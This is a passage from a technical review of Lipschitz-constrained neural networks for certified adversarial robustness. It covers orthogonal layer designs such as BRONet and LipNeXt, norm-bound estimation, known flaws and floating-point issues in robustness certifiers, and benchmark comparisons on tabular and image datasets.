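The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the column space of V. Q = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ subtracts this projection twice, which reverses the sign of that part of the vector and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. Q therefore preserves the vector's length. For V = (3, 4)ᵀ, the rows of Q are (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28), so Q sends (3, 4) to (−3, −4) and leaves the perpendicular vector (4, −3) unchanged.

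V must have fewer columns than rows. Brau and colleagues describe the trainable matrix as square, but for any invertible square V the formula gives Q = −I, so training could not change Q. With m columns, the formula requires inverting an m-by-m matrix, which takes less computation than inverting a matrix as wide as the layer.

The reflector is closely related to SLL. If the columns of V are orthonormal, then Q = I − 2VVᵀ, and the SLL block x − 2Vσ(Vᵀx + b) computes Qx plus a constant when all its ReLUs are active. Q is also a linear residual layer whose branch has norm 2, so the triangle inequality gives a bound of 3, while the norm of Q is 1. Like the Jacobian of an SLL block, Q is symmetric, so producing a general rotation takes at least two layers.

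For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula separately at each spatial frequency after a Fourier transform. The result would generally be as large as the image if converted back to an ordinary filter, so the layer multiplies in the frequency domain during both training and inference. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, point out that this requires complex numbers, which take about as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic and prevent BRONet from using fast low-precision hardware.

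### LipNeXt: updates on the manifold and shifts instead of convolutions

BRONet recomputes Q from V at every training step. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrices themselves and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it. LipNeXt multiplies the current matrix X by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and X exp(A) is too. LipNeXt computes A by multiplying the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG, where G is the gradient, by a small negative step size.

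Computing a matrix exponential exactly takes too long, so LipNeXt uses the first few terms of its Taylor series. If the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, it uses I + A + A²/2. It adds one or two more terms for larger updates, and computes the full exponential only when the norm is 1 or more. Once per epoch, it uses a singular value decomposition to replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

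The truncation error is small, but it can make the true Lipschitz constant exceed the computed bound. If A rotates a plane by a small angle θ, the three-term series stretches it by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). The longer series shrink it slightly, which cannot invalidate a certificate. Just below the limit of 0.05, the stretch is at most about 0.00002% per update, or 0.02% over an epoch of 1,000 updates in the same plane. A 32-block LipNeXt applies three orthogonal factors per block, so its true constant could reach about 1.02 before the correction. Hu and colleagues show that removing the correction lowers accuracy slightly, but they don't report how far the matrices drift.

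The paper's printed algorithm also omits the factor Xᵀ, so its update need not be skew-symmetric. If X is a 90-degree rotation in the plane, for example, the printed step multiplies X by a positive number, which stretches or shrinks every distance. The earlier equation includes Xᵀ and is correct, and the code may follow it. A singular value decomposition of a trained network's final matrices would show whether they are orthogonal.

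Manifold updates work on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution filters. LipNeXt therefore does without convolutions. It moves a sixteenth of the channels one pixel to the left and equal shares to the right, up and down, with values that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. The other three quarters stay in place. This shift S only rearranges numbers, so it preserves lengths. Each block computes

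σ(MRᵀS(R(x + p)) + b),

where R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix channels and p is a trainable pattern that marks positions. R lets each block shift a different combination of channels. The activation σ replaces three quarters of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the rest unchanged. There is no separate skip path.

Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem that is false as stated. They claim that a filter acting on one channel at a time, on images that wrap around at the edges, preserves lengths only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. But on a row of three pixels, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths. The conclusion holds for a k-by-k filter when the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, which covers the usual case of small filters on larger images.

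The savings allow much bigger networks. On a machine with eight H100 processors, Hu and colleagues measured 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million and 5.3 minutes for a LiResNet with 51 million.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

LiResNet needs the norm of I + W for every block, and it uses power iteration, as CPL does. The estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches one vector, so stopping early can make L too small and the certified radius too large.

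Gram iteration, which Blaise Delattre and colleagues proposed in 2023 for convolutional layers, approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with A_0 = W and repeatedly computes A_k = A_(k-1)ᵀA_(k-1), which squares the spectral norm each time. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm, so computing the Frobenius norm of A_k and taking the square root k times gives an upper bound on ‖W‖.

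For a diagonal W with entries 3 and 2, whose norm is 3, power iteration from the vector (1, 1) and Gram iteration give:

| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.550 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.859 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.969 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

After two iterations the power estimate is only 1% too low, but the errors multiply across layers. In a network with 20 such layers, L would be too small by a factor of about 1.23. An image with a correct radius of 0.12 would then appear to have a radius of 0.148 and be wrongly certified at 36/255. Starting from (0, 1), power iteration would return 2 at every step, because that vector has no component in the direction that W stretches most. A random starting vector almost always has some component in that direction, but convergence is slower when the component is small.

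Stopping Gram iteration early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but never too large. After k iterations the bound is at most r^(1/2^(k+1)) times the norm, where r is the rank of W, however close together the singular values are. For a matrix of rank 512, the overestimate is at most about 10% after five iterations and less than 0.08% after twelve. Each iteration takes more computation than a step of power iteration, because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector.

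### Flaws in the GloRo certifier

LiResNet builds on GloRo, which uses the norm product as a Lipschitz bound during training. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced GloRo in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) and found that this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller after GloRo training than after ordinary training. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler, Syeda and Murray found three ways to make GloRo's reference implementation issue false certificates.

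The first flaw is in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length of the vector before rescaling it. If a layer's weights are very small, this constant is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks at every iteration and the estimated norm is too low. With a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returned about 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an MNIST network that had 98.45% accuracy and no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. In a ReLU network without biases, these changes cancel, so the predictions and the true Lipschitz constant stay the same. The GloRo code nevertheless reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, Tobler and colleagues found a misclassified image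 within that radius.

The second flaw is in how the code handles ties. When it compares the winning class with its rivals, it excludes every class with the highest score instead of only the winner. If all scores are equal, no rivals remain and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

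The third flaw is numerical underflow. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, the smallest size that 32-bit numbers can hold at full precision, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified every input at every radius.

To rule out such errors, Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks a mathematical proof that the code is correct. The certifier uses Gram iteration with exact fractions. To keep the fractions from becoming enormous, it truncates them to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the error. It also uses upper bounds for square roots. The proof takes a few standard facts about matrix norms as axioms.

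On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers that nobody had manipulated, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, nearly the same as the 95.76% certified by the GloRo code, which uses power iteration. Computing the norms took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. It would accept a dense LiResNet with ReLU if each I + W were combined into a single matrix, but it would not accept a standard residual block.

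### Rounding in the network

Even a correct L is a bound for a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round, and rounding is not Lipschitz. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, turns 0.49 and 0.51 into 0 and 1, and any two such inputs on opposite sides of 0.5 end up 1 apart, however close they are. Floating-point rounding produces the same kind of jump, but a much smaller one.

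In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this matters for the verified certifier. In 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates for all three of the certifier's image networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He also searched images with ordinary pixel values at the usual radii and found no false certificates.

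An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem worse. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and L stays the same because it does not depend on biases. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the small signal added to the bias. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same attack on the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

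Murray's remedy keeps L for the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The margin over each rival class must exceed

L_m ε + E_x + E_ε,

where ε is the radius and L_m is the Lipschitz constant of the score difference. E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself, and E_ε bounds it at every point within the radius. Both errors grow from layer to layer. A separate check ensures that no intermediate value is too large for the number format.

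The allowance had little effect on MNIST, where the share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, partly because the bounds assume the worst case at every layer. Measuring the actual activations with 64-bit arithmetic raised the share to 27.52%. Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a bound on its rounding errors. For the CIFAR-10 network this took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours and gave almost identical norms.

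Murray's method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The error in a sum of n products can grow roughly in proportion to n × u, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, n × u is about 0.0002 with 32-bit numbers and 1.5 with 16-bit numbers.

This matters for LipNeXt, which trains in bfloat16, a format with only eight significant binary digits. At a width of 4,096, nu is 16. Hardware often adds up products at higher precision, which reduces this error, but storing the weights in bfloat16 causes another. A rotation with entries 0.6 and 0.8 is rounded to 0.6015625 and 0.80078125, which stretches every distance by about 0.16%. If all 96 factors of a 32-block network did this, together they would stretch distances by a factor of 1.16, and a certified radius of 36/255 would be valid only up to about 31/255. Errors in different layers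 are unlikely to compound this much, but a proof has to bound them, and Hu and colleagues give no such bound. Converting the finished weights to a higher precision and restoring orthogonality before certification would remove most of the problem.

### Which errors also affect LMI layers

The LMI layers share some of these weaknesses. CPL depends on power iteration but could use Gram iteration instead, because overestimating ‖W‖ only weakens the branch slightly.

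SLL and AOL do not iterate, but the original SLL code added a constant to avoid division by zero, which was the same kind of mistake as GloRo's. Rounding can also make the entries of T too small, especially when the weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and their dot products come from large terms that cancel. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons whose weight vectors have equal length, the worst-case error in an entry of T is about 6% in 32-bit arithmetic and one part in ten billion in 64-bit. A larger T is always valid, so it is enough to compute T once in 64-bit arithmetic after training and increase each entry slightly.

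The sandwich layer uses a Cayley transform, and rounding leaves PPᵀ + QQᵀ slightly different from the identity. The proof of its Lipschitz bound needs only PPᵀ + QQᵀ ⪯ I, which means that the matrix [P Q] has a spectral norm of at most 1. Gram iteration can bound that norm, and if the bound exceeds 1, dividing P and Q by it restores the guarantee. LDLT-R is numerically less stable, so it is safer to check its LMI directly with the stored weights. A direct check is also safer for multipliers from an SDP solver, which satisfy M ⪯ 0 only up to the solver's tolerance.

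Rounding during inference affects every design, however tight its Lipschitz bound L. Murray's attack would work on LMI layers too, because the biases cancel out of the LMI. His theory covers only feed-forward networks, but part of it applies directly to residual networks. If a residual block has a proven Lipschitz constant of 1, it cannot enlarge the rounding error that reaches it from earlier blocks. An extension would still have to bound the new rounding errors from computing the branch and adding it to the skip path.

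## Accuracy and certified accuracy on tabular data

Juston and colleagues compared six of these designs on 121 tabular classification datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that covers subjects such as physics, geology and biology. Each input is a row of measurements or categories. The designs were AOL, orthogonal layers, SLL, sandwich layers, and the team's own LDLT-L and LDLT-R. Each network was meant to have L = 1, but LDLT-R can exceed this because its derivation omits a term.

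### The networks and their training

The datasets have between 3 and 262 input features and between 2 and 100 classes. Günter Klambauer and colleagues selected them in 2017 and prepared them for four-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into four parts and trains four networks. Juston and colleagues trained every network for at most 100 epochs with the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. They halved the learning rate when validation accuracy stalled for eight epochs and stopped training after 30 epochs without improvement. The loss was cross-entropy, weighted so that rare classes counted as much as common ones.

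To make the comparison fair, they say, they gave every network four hidden layers. The width was four times the number of inputs, with a minimum of 32 and a maximum of 512, rounded to a power of two. Each network ended in a normalised linear layer. Their parameter counts, however, show that the networks differed in size:

| Design | Smallest network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | 282 | 694,837 |
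| Orthogonal | 285 | 694,840 |
| Sandwich | 615 | 1,520,140 |
| SLL | 1,558 | 1,084,073 |
| LDLT-L | 3,366 | 929,297 |
| LDLT-R | 3,463 | 1,063,442 |

The smallest AOL network can't have four hidden layers of 32 neurons, because that would need more than 3,000 weights. Its parameter count fits three hidden layers of ten neurons. With three inputs and two classes, the first layer has 40 parameters, the next two have 110 each and the final layer has 22, for a total of 282. The same calculation reproduces both counts for AOL and sandwich layers exactly if each network has three hidden layers and the number of neurons in each layer is ten or twice the number of inputs, whichever is larger. The orthogonal networks have three more parameters than the AOL networks, so they probably have the same shape.

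LDLT-L does have four hidden layers of the stated width, so its layers are wider than those of the sandwich networks on nearly all the datasets. Comparisons among AOL, orthogonal and sandwich layers are fair, but comparisons of these layers with the LDLT networks also reflect differences in size. So do comparisons between SLL and LDLT-R on small datasets, where LDLT-R has about twice as many parameters.

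### Results

LDLT-L and the sandwich network had almost the same mean clean accuracy, 72.2%. LDLT-R reached 70.2%, the orthogonal network 69.7% and AOL 63.0%. These means hide large differences between datasets, with standard deviations of about 19 to 23 percentage points, so Juston and colleagues also ranked the six designs on each dataset. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best:

| Design | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 | CRA at 255/255 |
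|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.57 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| LDLT-R | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.55 |
| SLL | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.36 | 3.31 |
| Orthogonal | 3.83 | 3.42 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| LDLT-L | 2.43 | 3.79 | 4.06 | 4.14 | 4.20 |
| AOL | 5.11 | 5.64 | 5.60 | 5.73 | 5.56 |

Sandwich layers had the highest mean CRA at every certified radius, even though their networks were narrower than the LDLT ones on most datasets. They reached 55.9% at 72/255 and 48.4% at 108/255, compared with 52.9% and 44.9% for LDLT-R. LDLT-L ranked first on clean accuracy but fifth on CRA, with 42.9% and 35.4% at the same two radii.

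Juston and colleagues compared each pair of designs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sign and relative size of the difference between two designs on each dataset, and corrected for the number of pairs. On clean accuracy, they found no difference between LDLT-L and sandwich layers, and both beat the other four designs. On CRA, sandwich layers beat every other design at every radius, and LDLT-R beat all but the sandwich layers.

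The stricter Nemenyi test requires a difference of 0.685 between average ranks. The lead of sandwich layers over LDLT-R just meets this threshold at the three smaller radii but not at 255/255, where it is 0.64. Both tests also treat the datasets as independent, but some are not. For example, acute inflammation and acute nephritis contain the same 120 patients with different labels.

Juston and colleagues say that adding layers did not change the rankings. A table in their online repository (commit *Delete UCI_N6*) appears to come from six-layer networks. Its average ranks on CRA are 2.04 for sandwich layers, 2.56 for LDLT-R and 3.26 for SLL, which supports the claim for the leading designs.

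### The claimed gain over SLL

The paper's abstract claims accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL. LDLT-R showed no such gain in clean accuracy. It was more accurate than SLL on 66 datasets, less accurate on 54 and tied on one. The median difference was 0.19 percentage points, with a corrected p-value of 0.57. LDLT-L had significantly higher clean accuracy than SLL, but its median gain was only 1.1 percentage points.

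The paper's conclusion applies the same range to LDLT-R's certified accuracy, where the reported figures do differ. LDLT-R had the higher CRA on 81 datasets at 36/255 and on 83 at 72/255. The median gains were 1.2 and 1.9 points, respectively. At 72/255, mean CRA was 52.9% for LDLT-R and 49.8% for SLL, a gain of 3.2 points before rounding, or 6.4% of SLL's value. The claimed range may therefore refer to relative gains in mean CRA.

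The missing cross term casts doubt on this advantage. LDLT-R has one skip matrix and one scalar more than LDLT-L, which is consistent with a network with a single residual block. If the code avoids the paper's faulty Cholesky formulas, dividing every certified radius by 1.25 makes the certificates valid. The proven CRA at 72/255 is then at least the reported CRA at 90/255. Interpolating between the reported figures for 72/255 and 108/255 puts this lower bound at about 48.9%, slightly below SLL's 49.8%. The correction could therefore remove LDLT-R's lead in mean CRA at this radius.

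This is the worst case, and the trained networks may violate the bound by less or not at all. But training rewards large score differences, so it may favour weights that exceed the bound. Sandwich layers don't have this problem, since Wang and Manchester prove that the layers' weights satisfy the LMI.

Computing an independent bound from the released weights would settle the question. The scores are H(Ax + Bw_n) plus a constant, where H is the matrix of the final linear layer, so replacing A with HA and B with HB in the matrix M gives one LMI for the whole network. M has just over a hundred rows for the networks with 32 neurons per layer and about 2,000 for the largest. With every multiplier set to 1, an eigenvalue calculation gives a first bound, which an SDP solver can then lower.

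Computing the spectral norm of a ReLU network's Jacobian at test rows is also a quick way to find violations of the claimed Lipschitz bound of 1. The norm at a row is the largest factor by which the network stretches small changes to that row, so a single value above 1 would disprove the bound.

### Small margins in LDLT-L

The result files that Juston and colleagues published on Hugging Face suggest that LDLT-L's CRA is low partly because its best epoch can come early in training. On one fold of the acute inflammation data, LDLT-L classified all 72 test rows correctly but certified none of them, even at 36/255. Its best epoch was the sixth, when validation accuracy had already reached 100%. Another fold took 41 epochs and gave 92.9% accuracy with a CRA of 78.6%.

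If the code keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, it stops replacing them once that accuracy reaches 100%, even though further training might enlarge the margins. This would especially affect LDLT-L, because its layers shrink the signal at the start of training and so make the first margins small. Choosing the epoch by certified accuracy on the validation rows would show how much of the gap comes from this selection rule.

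### The size of the training sets

Ordinary four-fold cross-validation trains on three quarters of the rows and tests on the rest. The result files for LDLT-L and LDLT-R show nearly the reverse:

| Dataset | Training rows | Validation rows | Test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1,044 | 628 | 2,505 |
| Adult | 16,281 | 6,607 | 25,954 |
| Annealing | 100 | 167 | 631 |
| Balloons | 4 | 1 | 11 |

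For Adult and Annealing, the networks' training sets have as many rows as the official test sets, so the code seems to have swapped the official training and test sets. If it did so for all six designs, the ranking still fairly compares how well they learn from few examples, but it may not hold for larger training sets. The results for the smallest datasets are mostly noise. On the Balloons fold in the table, the choice of weights depended on a single validation row, and LDLT-R classified five of the 11 test rows correctly.

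### Baselines without a constraint

The study includes no unconstrained network, so it can't show how much the Lipschitz constraint reduces accuracy. Klambauer and colleagues prepared the datasets for their work on self-normalising networks, which have no such constraint. Subtracting the study's accuracies from theirs would give a misleading estimate of the reduction. A network trained on three quarters of the rows has three times as much data as one trained on a quarter, and that alone can raise accuracy. The class weights also affect the comparison, because they can lower ordinary accuracy while improving results on rare classes.

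A proper baseline would use the same rows, layer widths, loss and stopping rule, with ordinary weight matrices in place of the constrained ones. It would also need a fixed parameter count, because the six designs differ so much in size.

The task in Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and about 76% of the people in the dataset do not. A classifier that always predicts the lower income therefore has an accuracy of about 76%, and because its prediction never changes, its CRA is also about 76% at every radius. On one fold, LDLT-R had a higher clean accuracy, 81.2%, but a lower CRA, 74.7% at radius 36/255 and 39.6% at 255/255. The constant classifier is useless in practice, so reporting CRA separately for each class would be more informative for unbalanced data.

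### What a radius means for a table

The radii come from image research and are measured in steps of a pixel value, which tabular features don't have. The result files list a mean and standard deviation for each feature, with a deviation of exactly 1 for features that were constant in the training rows. This suggests that the code subtracts the mean and divides by the deviation, using 1 in place of a zero deviation. If so, a radius of 36/255 is 0.141 standard deviations, shared among all features.

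In Adult, age has a standard deviation of about 13.7 years, so this radius allows age to change by 1.9 years if no other feature changes. If all 14 features change by equal numbers of standard deviations, each can change by only 0.038, or about half a year for age. The size of the allowed change also depends on the dataset. In Annealing, the features' standard deviations range from 0.066 to 1,742 in their stored units, so the same radius allows a change of 0.009 in one feature and 246 in another.

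Certificates at these radii don't cover changes to binary features. If a feature's two values are 1 apart and a share p of the training rows has one of them, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most one half. Switching the value therefore moves the standardised input by at least 2, twice the largest radius in the study. All four features in Balloons are binary, and no two different balloons are closer than 1.94 on the fold above, so no change of length 1 can turn one balloon into another and overturn a correct prediction. LDLT-R still certified only three of its five correct predictions at 255/255, because the certificate also has to cover points between the two values, which no balloon can have.

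For features with more than two categories, the changes a certificate covers also depend on the arbitrary order in which the categories are numbered. Adult has eight categorical features, but the network has only 14 inputs, so each category must be represented by a single number. If a feature has k equally common categories numbered in order, neighbouring numbers are √(12/(k² − 1)) standard deviations apart. For 14 occupations this is 0.25, so a certificate at 72/255 (about 0.28) covers a change to the next occupation in the list, but not a change from the first to the last, which are 3.2 apart. Giving each category its own 0-or-1 input would remove the dependence on order.

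The radii are also larger relative to the spread of the data than they are for images. With d standardised features, the root-mean-square distance between two random rows is √(2d), which is 5.3 for Adult, and a radius of 36/255 is 2.7% of that. For CIFAR-10, whose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the corresponding distance is about 20, and the same radius is 0.7% of it. CRA at a given radius therefore measures robustness to a larger relative change on tables than on images.

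For practical use, it makes more sense to base the distance on the application. Dividing each numeric feature by a change that matters, such as one year of age or the error of a measuring instrument, makes a radius of 1 equal to that change in any single feature. Categorical features do not need a Lipschitz certificate if they have only a few combinations, because the network can process each combination separately. A certificate for the numeric features then covers small changes in those features for each combination.

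## Accuracy and certified accuracy on images

Researchers have tested most of these designs on the image datasets CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100), Tiny-ImageNet (200) and ImageNet (1,000). The best CRA at 36/255 is now about 82% on CIFAR-10 but about 41% on ImageNet. Certified networks also still have lower clean accuracy than unconstrained ones.

### Published scores

Most of the figures below come from the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues, who took many of them from earlier papers. The LiResNet figures for Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet come from the original LiResNet paper by Hu and colleagues. Accuracies are percentages of test images, and "generated" means the training data included images from a diffusion model. The rows dated before 2025 are mainly of historical interest.

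| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated | Clean | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CPL (2021) | 236M | No | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| | AOL (2022) | 136M | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| | SLL (2023) | 236M | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| | LiResNet (2024 version) | 83M | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| | BRONet (2025) | 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
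| | BRONet (2025) | 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 512M | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CPL (2021) | 236M | No | 47.8 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| | AOL (2022) | 136M | No | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
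| | SLL (2023) | 236M | No | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| | Sandwich (2023) | 26M | No | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | LiResNet (2024 version) | 83M | No | 53.0 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 |
| | BRONet (2025) | 68M | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | BRONet (2025) | 68M | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | No | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
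| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | Yes | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 512M | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL (2023) | 1.1B | No | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| | Sandwich (2023) | 39M | No | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| | LiResNet (2023) | 49M | No | 44.6 | 30.6 | – | – |
| | LiResNet (2023) | 49M | Yes | 46.7 | 33.6 | – | – |
| | BRONet (2025) | 75M | No | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
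| | LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | No | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet (2023) | 86M | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | – | – |
| | BRONet (2025) | 86M | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| | BRONet (2025) | 86M | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 1B | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 2B | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, is also the newest certified image classifier that Brau and colleagues discuss in their tutorial later that year.

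The ranking depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 without generated data, AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but the highest CRA at 108/255. In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues call this the only score on which LipNeXt does not lead, but at the same radius SLL also beats both LipNeXt networks on CIFAR-10, with 47.1%, and ties with the larger one on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt with 64 million parameters has a CRA only 0.6 percentage points higher than BRONet with 68 million at the smallest radius, 36/255, but 3.4 points higher at 108/255. Its clean accuracy is 0.1 points lower.

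The LipNeXt paper claims a 3-point gain over BRONet in certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 36/255. This is true if neither network uses generated data. With generated data, BRONet comes within 0.5 points of the largest LipNeXt, which has 23 times as many parameters.

Hu and colleagues also trained LipNeXt networks for a radius of 1, about seven times 36/255. The one with two billion parameters reached a CRA of 22.4% at that radius, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. This LipNeXt network's clean accuracy was 41.0%, 16 points below that of the LipNeXt network of the same size trained for 36/255.

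The usual radius of 36/255 is also a weaker test on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that length can change 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image by one intensity level each, but less than 1% of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image.

Some scores differ between papers. For the same SLL network on CIFAR-10, the LiResNet paper lists a CRA of 65.8% at 36/255 and the LipNeXt paper lists 64.8%. The correction of the SLL code in October 2023 probably explains the difference. For LiResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, the original paper reports a CRA of 30.6% with 49 million parameters, but the LipNeXt paper lists 26.2% with 83 million. Using the original score, the larger LipNeXt leads LiResNet by 4.4 points instead of 8.8. The LiResNet paper also gives the size of its ImageNet model as 86 million parameters, while the LipNeXt paper gives it as 51 million.

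### The gap to unconstrained networks

The best unconstrained networks have exceeded 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 95% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet for several years. Using these round figures as minimums, the gaps to the best certified networks in the table are:

| Dataset | Unconstrained, clean | Certified network, clean | Gap in points | CRA at 36/255 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
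| CIFAR-10 | Over 99 | 92.7 | Over 6 | 81.7 | Over 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Over 95 | 63.6 | Over 31 | 55.2 | Over 39 |
| ImageNet | Over 90 | 57.0 | Over 33 | 41.2 | Over 48 |

These gaps reflect differences in training data as well as the Lipschitz constraint, because the unconstrained networks were first trained on very large collections of other images. Unconstrained networks trained only on each dataset's own images reach clean accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10 and over 80% on ImageNet. That is about 10 points higher than LipNeXt without generated data on CIFAR-10, and at least 23 points higher on ImageNet.

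A 1-Lipschitz network can reach much higher clean accuracy if it is not trained for large certified radii. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 1-Lipschitz network with fewer than three million parameters. A network with the same kind of layer, but trained for robustness, had 74% clean accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy. Much of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to depend on the size of the margin used in training.

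### Certified and empirical robustness

Adversarially trained networks have higher robust accuracy than certified ones, but researchers measure theirs by attacking the network and counting the correctly classified images for which no attack succeeds. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the best such networks for CIFAR-10 have scored about 85% since 2023 against Euclidean perturbations of length 0.5, or about 128/255. The best CRA in the table at 108/255 is 55.8%, about 29 points lower even though the radius is smaller.

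The empirical figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because an attack can miss a perturbation that would succeed, whereas CRA is a lower bound. At 108/255, the true robust accuracy of the largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt lies between its CRA of 55.8% and its clean accuracy of 92.7%. An adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be well below 85% if a better attack exists.

The 29-point difference may therefore reflect a real difference in robustness, a loose Lipschitz bound, weak attacks or a mixture of these. Running the same attacks on LipNeXt would give a fairer comparison. It would also give an upper bound on LipNeXt's robust accuracy, and the certificates could underestimate that accuracy by at most the gap between this bound and the CRA.

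We can learn little about which network is more robust by comparing LipNeXt's CRA of 81.7% with the empirical record on CIFAR-10, which Brau and colleagues put at 74%, because the two figures are for different kinds of perturbation. The record is for perturbations that can change every number in the image by up to 8 steps, so their Euclidean length can reach 8√3072/255, or about 1.74. This is about 12 times LipNeXt's limit of 36/255. But a perturbation of Euclidean length 36/255 can change a single number by 36 steps, which the other limit forbids, so neither set of perturbations contains the other.

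In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that randomised smoothing has higher reported certified accuracy than LiResNet on ImageNet at the same radius, though its certificates are only probabilistic. Smoothing needs about 100,000 extra passes through the network per image to limit the rate of false certificates to 0.1%, so researchers usually test it on only 500 of the 50,000 validation images. LiResNet certified all 50,000 in less than a minute.

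### Comparing layers under similar conditions

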